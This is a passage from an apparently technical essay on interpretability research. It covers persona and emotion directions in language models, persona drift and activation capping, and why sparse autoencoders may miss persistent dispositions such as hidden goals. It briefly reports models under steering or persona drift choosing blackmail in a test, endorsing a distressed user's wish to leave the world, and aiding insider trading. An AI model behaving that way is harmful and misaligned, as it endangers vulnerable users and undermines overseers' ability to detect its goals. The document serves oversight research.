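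Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the roles, which points in nearly the same direction. Steering a model along this axis changes its behaviour. When Qwen was told to act as a debugger and then asked its name, it normally gave its real one, but when steered away from the Assistant it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

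Persona space is small enough to store in dedicated dimensions, since even 19 dimensions would take up less than 0.5% of a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Its components also accounted for a substantial share of the variance in activations on ordinary chat responses, between 19% and 34%.

Traits that exclude each other can also share a dimension. Lambert reports that Feng and colleagues extracted vectors for both ends of each "Big Five" personality dimension. The vectors for "outgoing" and "solitary" pointed in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.84 (−1 is exactly opposite), while vectors from different personality dimensions overlapped little. This resembles the antipodal pairs in the toy model, although here the two traits may be opposite ends of one graded feature.

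The axes seem to exist before training makes the Assistant dominant. When Lu and colleagues fed the same responses to the base version of Gemma, which has had no assistant training, they found nearly identical components. Any one character is rare in the documents such a model trains on, but most text has some kind of speaker or author. A feature for "pirate" could therefore be sparse, while an axis from theatrical to matter-of-fact would vary on nearly all text. A few such axes could represent many rare characters as combinations of values, without a separate always-on feature for each.

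That reading goes beyond what the study measured. It compared averages over many responses, which removes any variation between tokens. The remaining 30% of the variance among roles could be spread over many more directions. The study also doesn't show that the model reserves these dimensions, since thousands of sparse features could still overlap with them.

### Drift and activation capping

Lu and colleagues found that a persona's value can change during a conversation, which would not happen if it were a constant offset. They used simulated users to run 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed near the Assistant end of the axis when they helped with code or writing, but drifted towards the other end in conversations that resembled therapy or concerned the nature of AI. Some replies became harmful. For example, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish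 to leave the world behind.

The researchers found that a numerical summary of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variance in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variance in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. This fits a persona that the model largely works out afresh for each reply. Gradual drift could still reflect a position that the model carries forward and slowly changes, because the user's latest message itself depends on what came before.

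In one conversation, Qwen had accepted the role of an information broker who helped with insider trading, and its position started far from the Assistant end. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the position readily returned to its usual range, and Qwen refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. Other personas may be harder to leave. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Ududec and colleagues in which a model that had slipped into an "evil" persona was difficult to steer back.

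To test whether the drift causes the harmful replies, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which prevents the projection onto the Assistant Axis from falling below a threshold τ. If h is the activation and v is the axis, scaled to length 1, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the threshold is 10 and the projection is 12, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. If the projection is 7, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3v, which raises the projection to 10. The researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections they had recorded, which was close to the Assistant's average.

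Capping eight layers of Qwen or 16 layers of Llama reduced harmful responses to prompts that assign a dangerous persona by nearly 60%, without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. It also prevented the worst replies in the example conversations. The position on the axis therefore affects behaviour, but because the cap applied to every token, including the user's, the experiment does not show which tokens need to carry the signal.

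### During the user's turn

Beckmann and Butlin studied this directly in two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B. They used a conversation in which the model gradually comes to claim that it is conscious. They call the character that makes this claim Aura, the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious beings that some users believe they have found in chatbots.

In the first experiment, Beckmann and Butlin capped the Assistant Axis only while the model was writing. The model's own turns then stayed near the Assistant end instead of drifting towards Aura, but the projections during the user's turns were almost the same as without capping. If the model had kept its persona's position on the axis while reading, capping should have changed those projections too. From this, they conclude that the persona is active only while the model writes, and that the model uses the same axis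 to represent the user during the user's turns.

The second experiment tested how a persona survives these gaps. For every token, a transformer stores vectors called keys and values, which later positions read through attention. Beckmann and Butlin took a finished Aura conversation and, without changing its text, shifted the stored entries along the Assistant Axis by about 15%, in 16 middle layers and only at tokens the model had written. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original entries and a language model every time with the shifted ones. On 12 further questions, another model scored the answers on a scale from 0 (the Assistant) to 9 (Aura), and the edit lowered the average from 5.5 to 2.1.

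Qwen therefore reconstructs its persona at least partly from activations stored during its earlier turns. The remaining 2.1 points may come from other influences, such as the unchanged text. Beckmann and Butlin describe both results as preliminary, and they used a conversation designed to bring out an unusual persona.

*Steering at the Source* (2026) provides some independent support for the idea that attention plays a role. It tracks persona vectors through the layers of two smaller models. Their directions change gradually at first, then sharply after a single attention layer (the 20th in Qwen 2.5 7B and the 14th in Llama 3.1 8B), and then remain stable. Adding a persona vector to the output of one component at a time substantially strengthened the trait almost only at those same attention layers. This would be expected if attention brings in persona information from elsewhere in the text,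 but it doesn't show which earlier tokens the information comes from.

The model may still do something related to the Assistant while it reads. Danilov and colleagues found four latents in an early layer of Gemma that, when steered, bring back the Assistant while the model is playing a character. For example, the model starts to comment on how it would play a dog instead of playing one. With three of the four, this worked even after the character had spoken, but only if the steering covered at least part of a later user turn. They suggest the model calls up the Assistant as it processes the user's request. This is compatible with the Qwen result if the model prepares its persona in early layers during the user's turn and moves along the axis only when it replies.

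### Emotions

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at differences between tokens. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and derived a vector for each emotion from the average activations. Steering with the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to use blackmail in a test scenario.

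They describe the vectors as "locally scoped", meaning that each represents the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text rather than tracking one character's mood throughout. When a text described two people with different emotions and later mentioned one of them again, that person's emotion became active again in later layers while the other's stayed low. The model seems to retrieve a person's emotion when it becomes relevant to the text.

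Context can still have a lasting influence. In one test, a user said that a marriage had been going either really well or really badly, then described an anniversary party in identical words. In late layers, readings of the "happy" vector differed between the two versions throughout the shared description, though only slightly towards the end. The difference grew large again at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. Across other prompts, emotion readings at this colon correlated at 0.87 with the average over the first 20 tokens of the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

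This test shows both a weak signal that persists and a strong one that appears at a particular token, which are two of the storage patterns. The density would be low with a threshold high enough to ignore the weak signal, but much higher with one low enough to count it.

The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character felt, using dialogues in which characters expressed the emotion, hid it or talked about something unrelated. On new dialogues of the same kinds, its accuracy was between 39% and 83%, compared with 6.7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, however, its readings were very weak, and the passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. They suggest that if the model does represent a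 lasting emotional state, it may do so nonlinearly or in the stored keys and values. Qwen seems to preserve its persona in its stored keys and values.

The direction that represents a signal may also depend on who is speaking. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another, nearly orthogonal set for the other speaker's. The model uses the same two sets whether the current speaker is the user or the Assistant, so the Assistant's emotion moves to a different direction when the user's turn begins. If personas work the same way, a reading on the Assistant Axis during the user's turn could miss a persona that the model still represents along another direction. This possibility weakens the case that the persona switches off.

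One of their results does resemble a constant offset. Assistant training increased the activation of vectors such as "brooding" and "reflective" and decreased that of vectors such as "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes were very similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts (a correlation of 0.90), so training seems to have shifted the model's emotional tone in much the same way whatever the subject. However, they measured this only at the colon before the reply, and the shift was somewhat larger on the difficult prompts.

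### Preferences and goals

There is less evidence on goals than on personas. The closest work concerns preferences, which could reflect a lasting goal but are easier to measure. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, and used the choices to score how much each model favoured each task. It then trained a probe to predict the score from the residual stream at the token that ends the user's message.

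On tasks it had not seen, the probe's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. In Gemma, adding the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other shifted the probability of choosing the first task between about 1% and 99%, depending on the sign. The same steering had no comparable effect in Qwen.

The probe's ratings changed with the persona. Under the default Assistant, Gemma's probe rated harmful tasks 4.5 points lower than harmless ones, but under an "evil" persona it rated them 1.2 points higher. A probe trained on a separate model that only encodes the content of text did not reverse its ratings. Gemma's direction therefore seems to represent how much the current character favours a task, rather than only the task's content.

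Here the preference lasts while its activation changes. In a model that consistently dislikes fraud, the direction for favouring a task would have a low activation when someone proposes a fraudulent task and a high one when the next request is for a poem. The rule that turns a task into a score stays the same, and it could be stored in the weights, with the persona as one of its inputs. The direction might be in use on many tokens where no feature for "opposes fraud" is active.

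The results may not hold for every model or every kind of persona. Gilg and colleagues found several orthogonal directions that all predicted preferences on similar tasks. In Qwen, a probe trained on the Assistant did not transfer to a version that had become sadistic through fine-tuning, or vice versa.

Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before the new line began, and attention carried its influence forward until the model reached the rhyme. This short-term plan is a goal in a modest sense, which the model set at one position and used at later ones.

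A rhyme lasts for only one line, though, and a preference score applies only to the current task. A goal such as gaining influence or avoiding replacement would have to shape behaviour across many tasks, and neither experiment tracked such a goal from token to token. A model could keep the goal active throughout or activate it only when an opportunity arose, and these results do not show which is more likely.

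## How a sparse autoencoder treats a signal that is always present

Any part of an activation can end up in an SAE's decoder bias, its latents or its reconstruction error. An auditor who reads a list of active latents sees only the part in the latents. Where an always-present signal ends up depends on how much it varies, how strong it is and what data the SAE was trained on.

### A constant offset

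If every activation vector contains the same vector c, adding c to the decoder bias reproduces it exactly on every token. A latent with the direction of c could also reproduce it, but it would have to be active on every token and would incur the sparsity penalty each time. Many SAEs subtract the decoder bias before encoding, which removes c from the encoder's input, and in the others the encoder bias can cancel c's effect on the latents. Training therefore favours a solution in which no latent represents c.

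The same applies, in part, to features that are not constant. For any given set of latents, the bias that minimises the squared error is the average of whatever the latents leave out. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports a small example, in which an SAE with a single latent was trained on activations built from two independent features, active on 25% and 20% of inputs. The latent learned the first feature. The decoder bias learned the direction of the second, with a length of 0.2, that feature's average value. The paper describes the bias as tracking a feature that is always on.

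If an on/off feature is active on a fraction p of tokens, the bias alone accounts for the same fraction of its average squared size. That is a fifth for the second feature in the experiment and 99% for a feature active on 99% of tokens.

Explained variance, the usual measure of reconstruction quality, does not reflect any of this. It compares the reconstruction error with the variation of the activations around their mean, and a constant component adds nothing to that variation.

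The offset still affects the model, because later layers take the whole residual stream as input. If researchers replace an activation with its reconstruction, the bias supplies the offset and the model behaves as before. The offset also stays in place when they set latents to zero one at a time to see what each does. They could inspect the bias, but it is a single vector that sums the averages of everything the latents don't capture, so a goal would not appear separately in it.

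### The Assistant in different training data

Whether the Assistant persona behaves like a constant offset depends on the SAE's training data. Suppose, as a simplification, that the persona adds a fixed vector v to every token the Assistant writes and nothing to other tokens.

An SAE can represent this with a latent in the direction of v that is active on the Assistant's tokens. Alternatively, the bias can contain all of v, and a latent in the direction −v can remove it from the other tokens. Both solutions are exact, but the penalty is proportional to the share of tokens on which the latent is active, so the reversed latent has a smaller penalty whenever v is present on more than half of the tokens. The table uses the illustrative densities from the previous section.

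| Training data | Tokens with v | Bias if no latent represents v | Cheapest latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant replies only | 100% | v | None needed |
| Mostly normal chats, both turns | 57% | 0.57v | −v, active on 43% |
| Documents with 2% chats | 1.1% | 0.011v | v, active on 1.1% |

If a sparse autoencoder is trained only on the Assistant's replies, its bias absorbs the persona and no latent represents it. If it is trained on whole chats, the latent with the lowest sparsity penalty is one that is active when the Assistant is not writing, so a person would probably label it "user's text". If it is trained on a broad mixture of documents, the persona can have an ordinary sparse latent, which is easy to find by comparing chats with other documents.

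This is arithmetic rather than an experimental result. Chanin and colleagues trained their language-model SAEs on the Pile, a large collection of documents, so their experiments do not compare the two kinds of data. The arithmetic also assumes that training finds the solution with the lowest loss.

If an SAE was trained on few or no chats, its bias does not contain v. When an auditor applies it to a chat, v must go into the reconstruction error or activate latents whose encoder directions happen to overlap with it. A latent for something else could then be active throughout the Assistant's replies.

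### Signals that vary around an average

Most dispositions probably vary in strength, so the value of a disposition's signal along its direction w can differ between tokens. A latent cannot be negative, so one with direction w can add to the reconstruction along w but never subtract from it. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe the reconstructions as lying in a cone, the set of points reachable by adding the dictionary's directions in non-negative amounts. An SAE therefore needs two opposite directions to represent values both above and below the bias along one line.

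If the bias contains the average m, the remainder is z = s − m, which can be positive or negative. Any number z satisfies

z = max(z, 0) − max(−z, 0).

One latent with direction w can output max(z, 0), and another with direction −w can output max(−z, 0). Together they reproduce the signal exactly. The two are never active together, and each has a density of 50% if the signal is above its average half the time. A threshold that ignores small deviations lowers both densities.

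A single latent could do the same if the bias contained the signal's lowest value and the latent measured how far the signal was above it. That latent would be active on nearly every token. For a signal spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average activation would be ½, while the two opposed latents have a combined average of only ¼, so an L1 penalty favours the pair. A penalty on the number of active latents favours the pair less clearly, since either solution uses about one latent per token. But if most values are close to the average, both latents in the pair can be off more often with little loss of accuracy.

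For a lopsided signal, the L1 penalty moves m, the value stored in the bias, from the mean towards the median, because the median minimises the average distance |s − m|. An extreme case is an on/off feature that is active on 90% of tokens. Its median is its "on" value, so the bias contains the feature and a latent marks its absence on the other 10%.

Sun and colleagues found antipodal pairs among the dense latents of Gemma. An SAE with such a pair would use one latent for each side of a trait that ranges from reserved to outgoing. An auditor who knew only the "outgoing" latent would see it switch off and might conclude that the SAE had stopped tracking the trait, even though the other latent now carried the information.

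### Weak signals

A signal also has to be strong enough to justify an active latent. Take one latent whose direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, and let z be the amount of that direction in the activation. With an L1 penalty, the best output f minimises

(z − f)² + λf,

which gives

f = max(z − λ/2, 0).

This rule is called soft thresholding. Any signal below λ/2 produces no activation, and any larger signal shrinks by λ/2. Shi and colleagues list this shrinkage as one reason SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly even when their directions are right.

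The rule favours strong, rare signals over weak, persistent ones. Suppose λ is 2, so the threshold is 1. A disposition has the value 0.8 throughout half of all conversations and −0.8 throughout the other half. Its mean is zero, so the bias does not capture it, and its average squared size is 0.64. Another feature has the value 5 on 1% of tokens and zero elsewhere, so its average squared size is only 0.25. The latent for the rare feature outputs 4 whenever the feature is active, while the disposition's two latents, one for each sign, are never active because 0.8 is below the threshold.

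JumpReLU also has a threshold, but without the shrinkage. If each active latent adds a penalty of λ, activating one lowers the loss when z² is greater than λ, and the latent then outputs the full value. With TopK, a weak persistent signal will lose its slot among the k active latents on tokens where many stronger features are active, and may get one on simpler tokens. Its latent would then switch on and off with the complexity of the text, even though the disposition had not changed. A strong persistent signal uses a slot on every token, so if k is 20, five such signals would leave 15 slots for everything else.

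Shi and colleagues similarly argue that, under the objective as a whole, leaving dense structure in the reconstruction error can be the better solution, because a dense latent incurs the penalty on many inputs. They cite work by Engels and colleagues suggesting that this error is partly systematic. In that work, a linear regression from the activation predicted the error vector with an average R² between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the SAE. Engels and colleagues attribute some of the error to a dense component of the activations, but their estimate of its size would be too high if errors introduced by the SAE itself were also linearly predictable.

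### What a threshold discards

A weak signal can be hard to detect on a single token but easy to detect over a conversation. Suppose a disposition raises the input to a latent by 0.2 on every token, other features add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the latent is active when its input exceeds 2. The latent is active on 2.3% of tokens without the disposition and 3.6% with it. Seeing it active on one token is therefore weak evidence of the disposition, which makes this only 1.6 times as likely.

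Over 400 tokens with independent noise, the mean input has a standard error of 1/√400, or 0.05, so the shift of 0.2 moves it by four standard errors. Counting active tokens is less sensitive, because the expected count rises from about 9 to about 14, which is 1.8 standard errors. Getting the same certainty from the counts would take about five times as many tokens.

Assuming independent noise is optimistic, because neighbouring tokens share a subject, a style and often a sentence. If the correlation between neighbouring tokens is 0.9 and falls off geometrically with distance, averaging 400 tokens reduces the noise only as much as averaging about 21 independent ones, and the shift is 0.9 standard errors. Noise that lasts for a whole conversation is worse, because a longer conversation doesn't average it out. If the subject of the conversation accounts for 10% of the noise variance, the standard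 error never falls below 0.32 noise standard deviations. Reducing it further requires averaging over many conversations on different subjects.

### Feature absorption

The latent for a strong general feature can also stay inactive on some tokens where the feature is present, because more specific latents represent it there. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024). It can occur when one feature, the child, is active only if another, the parent, is active too. In their main example, the parent is "starts with S" and the child is the word "short".

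They first showed it with four features at right angles to one another. One was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all four perfectly. When one of the rarer features (the child) could occur only together with the most frequent one (the parent), the parent's latent switched off whenever the child was present, and the child's latent had a direction that combined both features. The other two latents were unaffected.

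This solution activates fewer latents on average and is just as accurate. Let w₁ be the parent's direction and w₂ the child's. When both features are active, the activation is w₁ + w₂. A faithful dictionary needs two active latents to reproduce it, but an absorbing one needs only a single latent with the combined direction. With the densities in this experiment, the average number of these two latents active per input is 0.30 in the faithful solution and 0.25 in the absorbing one. An L1 penalty also favours absorption, though by less if all directions must have length 1, because the combined latent then needs an activation of √2 instead of 1.

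In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that appeared to detect tokens starting with S but was inactive on "short", where a latent for that word was active instead. The "short" latent's direction overlapped only slightly with that of a probe for initial S (a cosine similarity of 0.12), but its activation was about five times the general latent's usual level. Setting the "short" latent to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. This effect disappeared when the researchers removed the probe's direction from the latent beforehand. The model still represented the first letter, but the SAE had captured it in the "short" latent instead of the general one.

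They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. Shi and colleagues report that the average rate reached about 35% and note that this figure depends on three hand-set thresholds and on this one spelling task. The figure is probably an underestimate, since the measure ignores cases where several latents absorb the feature together.

An always-active feature is a parent of every other feature, because no other feature is ever active without it. If its value is constant, the bias already represents it and absorption gains nothing. A persona that is active only in replies is more likely to be absorbed. Latents for apologising to the user or offering further help might be active only when the Assistant speaks, and they could include the persona's direction. An "Assistant" latent would then be active only on the remaining reply tokens.

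If two latents that both include the persona's direction are active on the same token, the reconstruction includes it twice. Absorption therefore works best when the specific features are rarely active together, as with the identities of single tokens, and less well for a persona that accompanies many features active at the same time.

### Feature hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each feature. If an SAE has too few latents, it tends to mix correlated features, which Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. They demonstrated it with the same single-latent SAE by changing how the second feature depended on the first.

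When the second feature could occur only with the first, and did so 20% of the time, the latent learned the first feature plus about a quarter as much of the second. When the second feature occurred 10% of the time with the first and 20% of the time without it, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature.

Both results follow from minimizing squared error. Suppose the latent is active exactly when the first feature is. The best bias then contains the second feature's average when the latent is off, and the latent's direction contains the second feature's average when the latent is on minus its average when the latent is off. This difference is 0.2 in the first case and −0.1 in the second. It is zero for independent features, which is why the latent in the original experiment did not include the second feature. A stronger L1 penalty prevented the mixing when the features were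 positively correlated but not hierarchical, but it did not prevent it in these two cases.

To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. They checked whether the existing latents had lost components along the new latents' directions, using random directions for comparison. Hedging fell steeply as the SAE's width rose from 128 to 65,536 latents, but never reached zero. In one case, they added a single latent, which learned to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the largest component along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", the attribute that such links use.

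The traits of a persona are probably correlated, so hedging could mix some caution into a "formality" latent. Steering with that latent would then change both traits, and its activation would overstate the formality of a cautious but casual reply.

A wider SAE has less hedging but more absorption, so changing the width does not solve both problems. Matryoshka SAEs require the first latents in the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages those latents to represent general features. This reduces absorption but makes hedging worse, since the first latents are in effect a narrow SAE. Chanin and colleagues made the two errors nearly cancel in a toy model with one parent feature and three child features by adjusting the weight given to this requirement. They do not expect a single setting to work for all features.

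### The wrong sparsity level

SAEs can mix features even when they have enough latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied the effect of L0, the average number of active latents per token. They built activations from five features, each active on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. One feature was correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five exactly. With an L0 of 1.8, an SAE that started from the correct solution moved away from it during training, and the latents for the other four features each took on part of the correlated feature.

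They repeated the test with 50 features whose densities ranged from 5% to 34.5%, and with a true L0 of 11. The SAE recovered the features exactly when its L0 was also 11, and still learned many of them when its L0 was 18. When its L0 was 5, every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for the most frequent features were especially bad. At that L0, the incorrect dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one, so training favours the wrong features when L0 is too low.

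Dense features increase the L0 that an SAE needs. Thirty independent features with a density of 50% add 15 active features to the average token. Someone who chose L0 with only sparse features in mind would set it too low, which would probably degrade the frequent features most.

Many published SAEs may already have too low an L0. For SAEs trained on two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, probes that used a few latents worked best at an L0 of around 200, while many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. The toy experiments show that density alone does not prevent an SAE from recovering a feature. They do not test recovery from superposition, because their features were at right angles to one another.

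### Dense latents without dense features

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested superposition directly, with 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Most features were active on about 3% of inputs, with values between 1 and 2. In some settings, a fraction of the features were children that could be active only when their parent was. The SAEs used a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty, and had no decoder bias. The experiment followed a published protocol for testing when SAEs recover features and when they merge a parent with its child.

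In 200 training runs across ten settings, no SAE recovered all the features, and no latent met the definition of a merged pair. Recovery required every feature to have its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, but only 215 of the 51,200 features across all runs had one. The reconstructions were still nearly perfect. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase.

The average latent was active on between 23% and 48% of inputs, depending on the setting, while the average feature was active on 1.6% to 3.1%. Latents were therefore active 10 to 28 times as often as features. Doubling the training time in one setting changed almost nothing. Another 3,300 runs used a more common training procedure and covered all 165 settings in the protocol. None achieved a full recovery, though a third of these SAEs had only 128 latents, which was too few to make one possible.

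A dense latent is therefore not sufficient evidence of a dense feature. In all ten settings, the average latent was dense by the 10% criterion, although no feature was active on more than about 3% of inputs. The latent densities are somewhat inflated because the test counted any activation above 0.00000001, however little it contributed.

The missing decoder bias probably explains little of the result. When no features are nested, the mean of the activations accounts for only about 3% of their average squared length, so the latents had little constant signal to reproduce. But the test included neither a bias nor any always-active features, so it cannot show how an SAE would treat a lasting disposition.

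### When SAEs recover known features

The plain L1 design may matter more. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer designs on 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all features had the same density, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, which shares its budget of active latents across a batch of inputs, recovered only three features. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none, though all three of these designs still explained about 67% of the variance.

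Interference alone cannot explain Plascencia's result, because TopK succeeded on the data of Korznikov and colleagues, where interference was greater. By the formula for random directions, the noise in reading a feature is about a third of a typical active value in Plascencia's data and about half in theirs. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents per input, which leaves fewer alternative solutions. The two scores are not directly comparable, though, because Plascencia required a closer match and a separate latent for each feature.

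TopK's advantage shrank when the densities varied, as they do in language models. It then recovered 43% of the features, while the other designs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent, so within the tested range, features that were active more often were easier to recover. This test did not include dense features either, because the highest possible density was only about 6%.

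*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used a more realistic benchmark, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, correlations, hierarchies and basic densities of up to 40%. None of the five SAE designs performed perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite relatively poor reconstructions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the SAEs only 4,096 latents, reasoning that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has features. The SAEs therefore could not have given each feature its own latent.

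These tests contradict the simple rule that density makes SAEs miss features. SAEs recovered features with a density of 40% when there was no superposition and L0 was set correctly. With superposition, they learned the more frequent features in preference to rarer ones. None of the tests isolated a feature that was weak, variable and active on nearly every input, which is the case where thresholds should make recovery hardest.

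### Four ways to miss a feature

The claim that SAEs miss dispositions could mean several things. A researcher who has examples with and without the disposition can distinguish these meanings using probes, but not by searching a list of labelled latents. The table shows the typical pattern for each kind of miss.

| Kind of miss | Probe on the activations | Probe on all latents | Best single latent |
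|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Works | Fails | Unrelated |
| Split | Works | Works | Active on only part of the cases |
| Mixed | Works | Often works | Also responds to something else |
| Present but unlabelled | Works | Works | Accurate, with a wrong or missing label |

A disposition is absent from the autoencoder's features if the information about it is only in the decoder bias or the reconstruction error. For a truly constant offset, even a probe on the activations needs examples from another model, because the offset is present at every token in the model under study.

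An SAE can split one disposition across several latents. One cause is absorption. Another is what Bhalla and colleagues call tiling, where each latent covers a limited range of a continuous quantity. For example, an SAE might have separate latents for mild irritation and open hostility but none for hostility in general. Splitting need not reflect a real division in the model. Shi and colleagues give an example from Makelov and colleagues in which the data had only two underlying features, but a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieved a lower combined loss than the best dictionary of two.

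Hedging and a badly chosen L0 both produce mixed latents. A latent can also track a disposition accurately but go unlabelled because nobody recognises what it tracks, as could happen with a latent that marks the Assistant's absence. People can also be confident about a meaningless label. Shi and colleagues report that when annotators looked at the sentences that scored highest along random directions in BERT, an older language model, they found a pattern in 82% of cases, compared with 14% for random sets of sentences.

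If SAEs systematically miss lasting dispositions, the misses should recur across SAEs with different widths, sparsity levels and random initializations. They should also be more common for lasting dispositions than for sparse features that a probe can read equally well. This comparison is needed because SAEs miss many sparse features too.

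## Which frequently active latents have been found

The dense latents that researchers have identified in language models mostly track where a token is in the text, what kind of word it is, or what the model is about to predict. None of the known kinds represents a goal or a persona. However, researchers have classified dense latents in detail in only one model, which is small and not trained to chat, and they have explained fewer than half of that model's dense latents.

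Most of this evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a base model with 26 layers. They used Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, and trained a few SAEs of their own.

### Removing the dense subspace

Dense latents could be a by-product of SAE training. In Plascencia's synthetic data, the average latent was dense even though no feature was. To test this in a real model, Sun and colleagues took an SAE for layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and removed the directions of its dense latents from the activations. They then trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents.

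The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control SAE still learned many. The result held for dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If SAE training produced dense latents from any activations, the first SAE should have learned many too. The number of dense latents levelled off within about 100,000 steps, so longer training did not remove them.

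The experiment shows that something in that subspace causes dense latents, but it does not show that each latent matches a feature of the model. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that SAEs with different random starting points learned much the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Sparsity helps an SAE find a feature's direction because the feature is often off while others are on. If two signals are active on every token, latents that mix them can reproduce their sum with the same number of active latents as the correct pair, so the sparsity penalty does little to favor the correct pair.

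Most dense latents form antipodal pairs, because a latent that cannot be negative covers only one side of a line. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score. If e_i and d_i are the encoder and decoder directions of latent i, the score is

s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(e_i, e_j) · cos(d_i, d_j)

If another latent points the opposite way in both the encoder and the decoder, both cosines are close to −1 and the score is close to 1. Two copies of one latent would also score close to 1, but the researchers found none. The score rises strongly with density, and most latents active on more than 30% of tokens score above 0.9. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2, in another layer of Gemma and in TopK SAEs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the pattern mathematically for a simple case, in which the best SAE uses one latent for a sparse variable and two opposed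 latents for a dense one.

Some dense latents also lie along nearly the same line as the decoder bias. This would make sense if part of the model's roughly constant offset varies slightly in size from token to token, because a latent along that line can correct for the variation.

### Six kinds of dense latent

Sun and colleagues used automatic tests to sort the dense latents of every layer into six classes. They chose cutoffs they considered reasonable, and they do not expect the tests to be perfect.

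| Class | What it tracks | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance stronger than 0.4 |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts activity with an AUC above 0.75 |
| Context-binding | The current subject of the text | More than 75% of changes under steering go the expected way |
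| Entropy-regulating | How uncertain the model's prediction is | More than 20% of the encoder direction lies where it hardly affects the output directly |
| Next-letter | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share an initial |
| Principal-component | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with that direction |

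To study position latents, the researchers used 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each and measured distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. One latent seemed to track real paragraphs rather than formatting, because adding extra line breaks did not affect it. Position is a plausible candidate for a dense feature because it is always relevant to the model's predictions. For example, predicting a full stop depends on how long the sentence already is.

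The meaningful-word latents were identified by comparing latent activity with part-of-speech labels on about 200,000 tokens of text. Single categories such as "verb" were poor predictors of when the latents were active. A combined category of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs gave an AUC of about 0.8 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) for many dense latents in early layers.

The entropy-regulating latents work less directly. Entropy is high when a model spreads its prediction over many tokens. The model's last step multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to score each possible token, and some directions in the residual stream barely affect any score. Just before this step, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length, so a large component along one of these directions shrinks all the other components. This brings the scores closer together and makes the prediction less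 certain.

At layer 25, only 0.4% of latents aligned with these directions by the test in the table, but three quarters of those were dense, making up 40% of the layer's dense latents. Removing the signal of one antipodal pair made the model's predictions more certain. The effect was much smaller when the researchers froze the rescaling, as expected if the explanation is correct. Other latents in this class hardly affected entropy, so the class probably contains more than one kind of signal.

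Next-letter latents made up another 20% of the dense latents at layer 25. They concern the token the model is about to produce, unlike the spelling latents in the work on absorption, which respond to the current token. The test found 114 next-letter latents, but only 21 were dense. The others were often more specific, such as one for tokens beginning with "br" that was active on 0.6% of tokens.

One antipodal pair consistently lay close to the first principal component. Its meaning was unclear, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not remove the pair or produce many more like it. Most other dense latents were largely unrelated to the top five principal components, so dense latents do not just reproduce the directions with the most variance.

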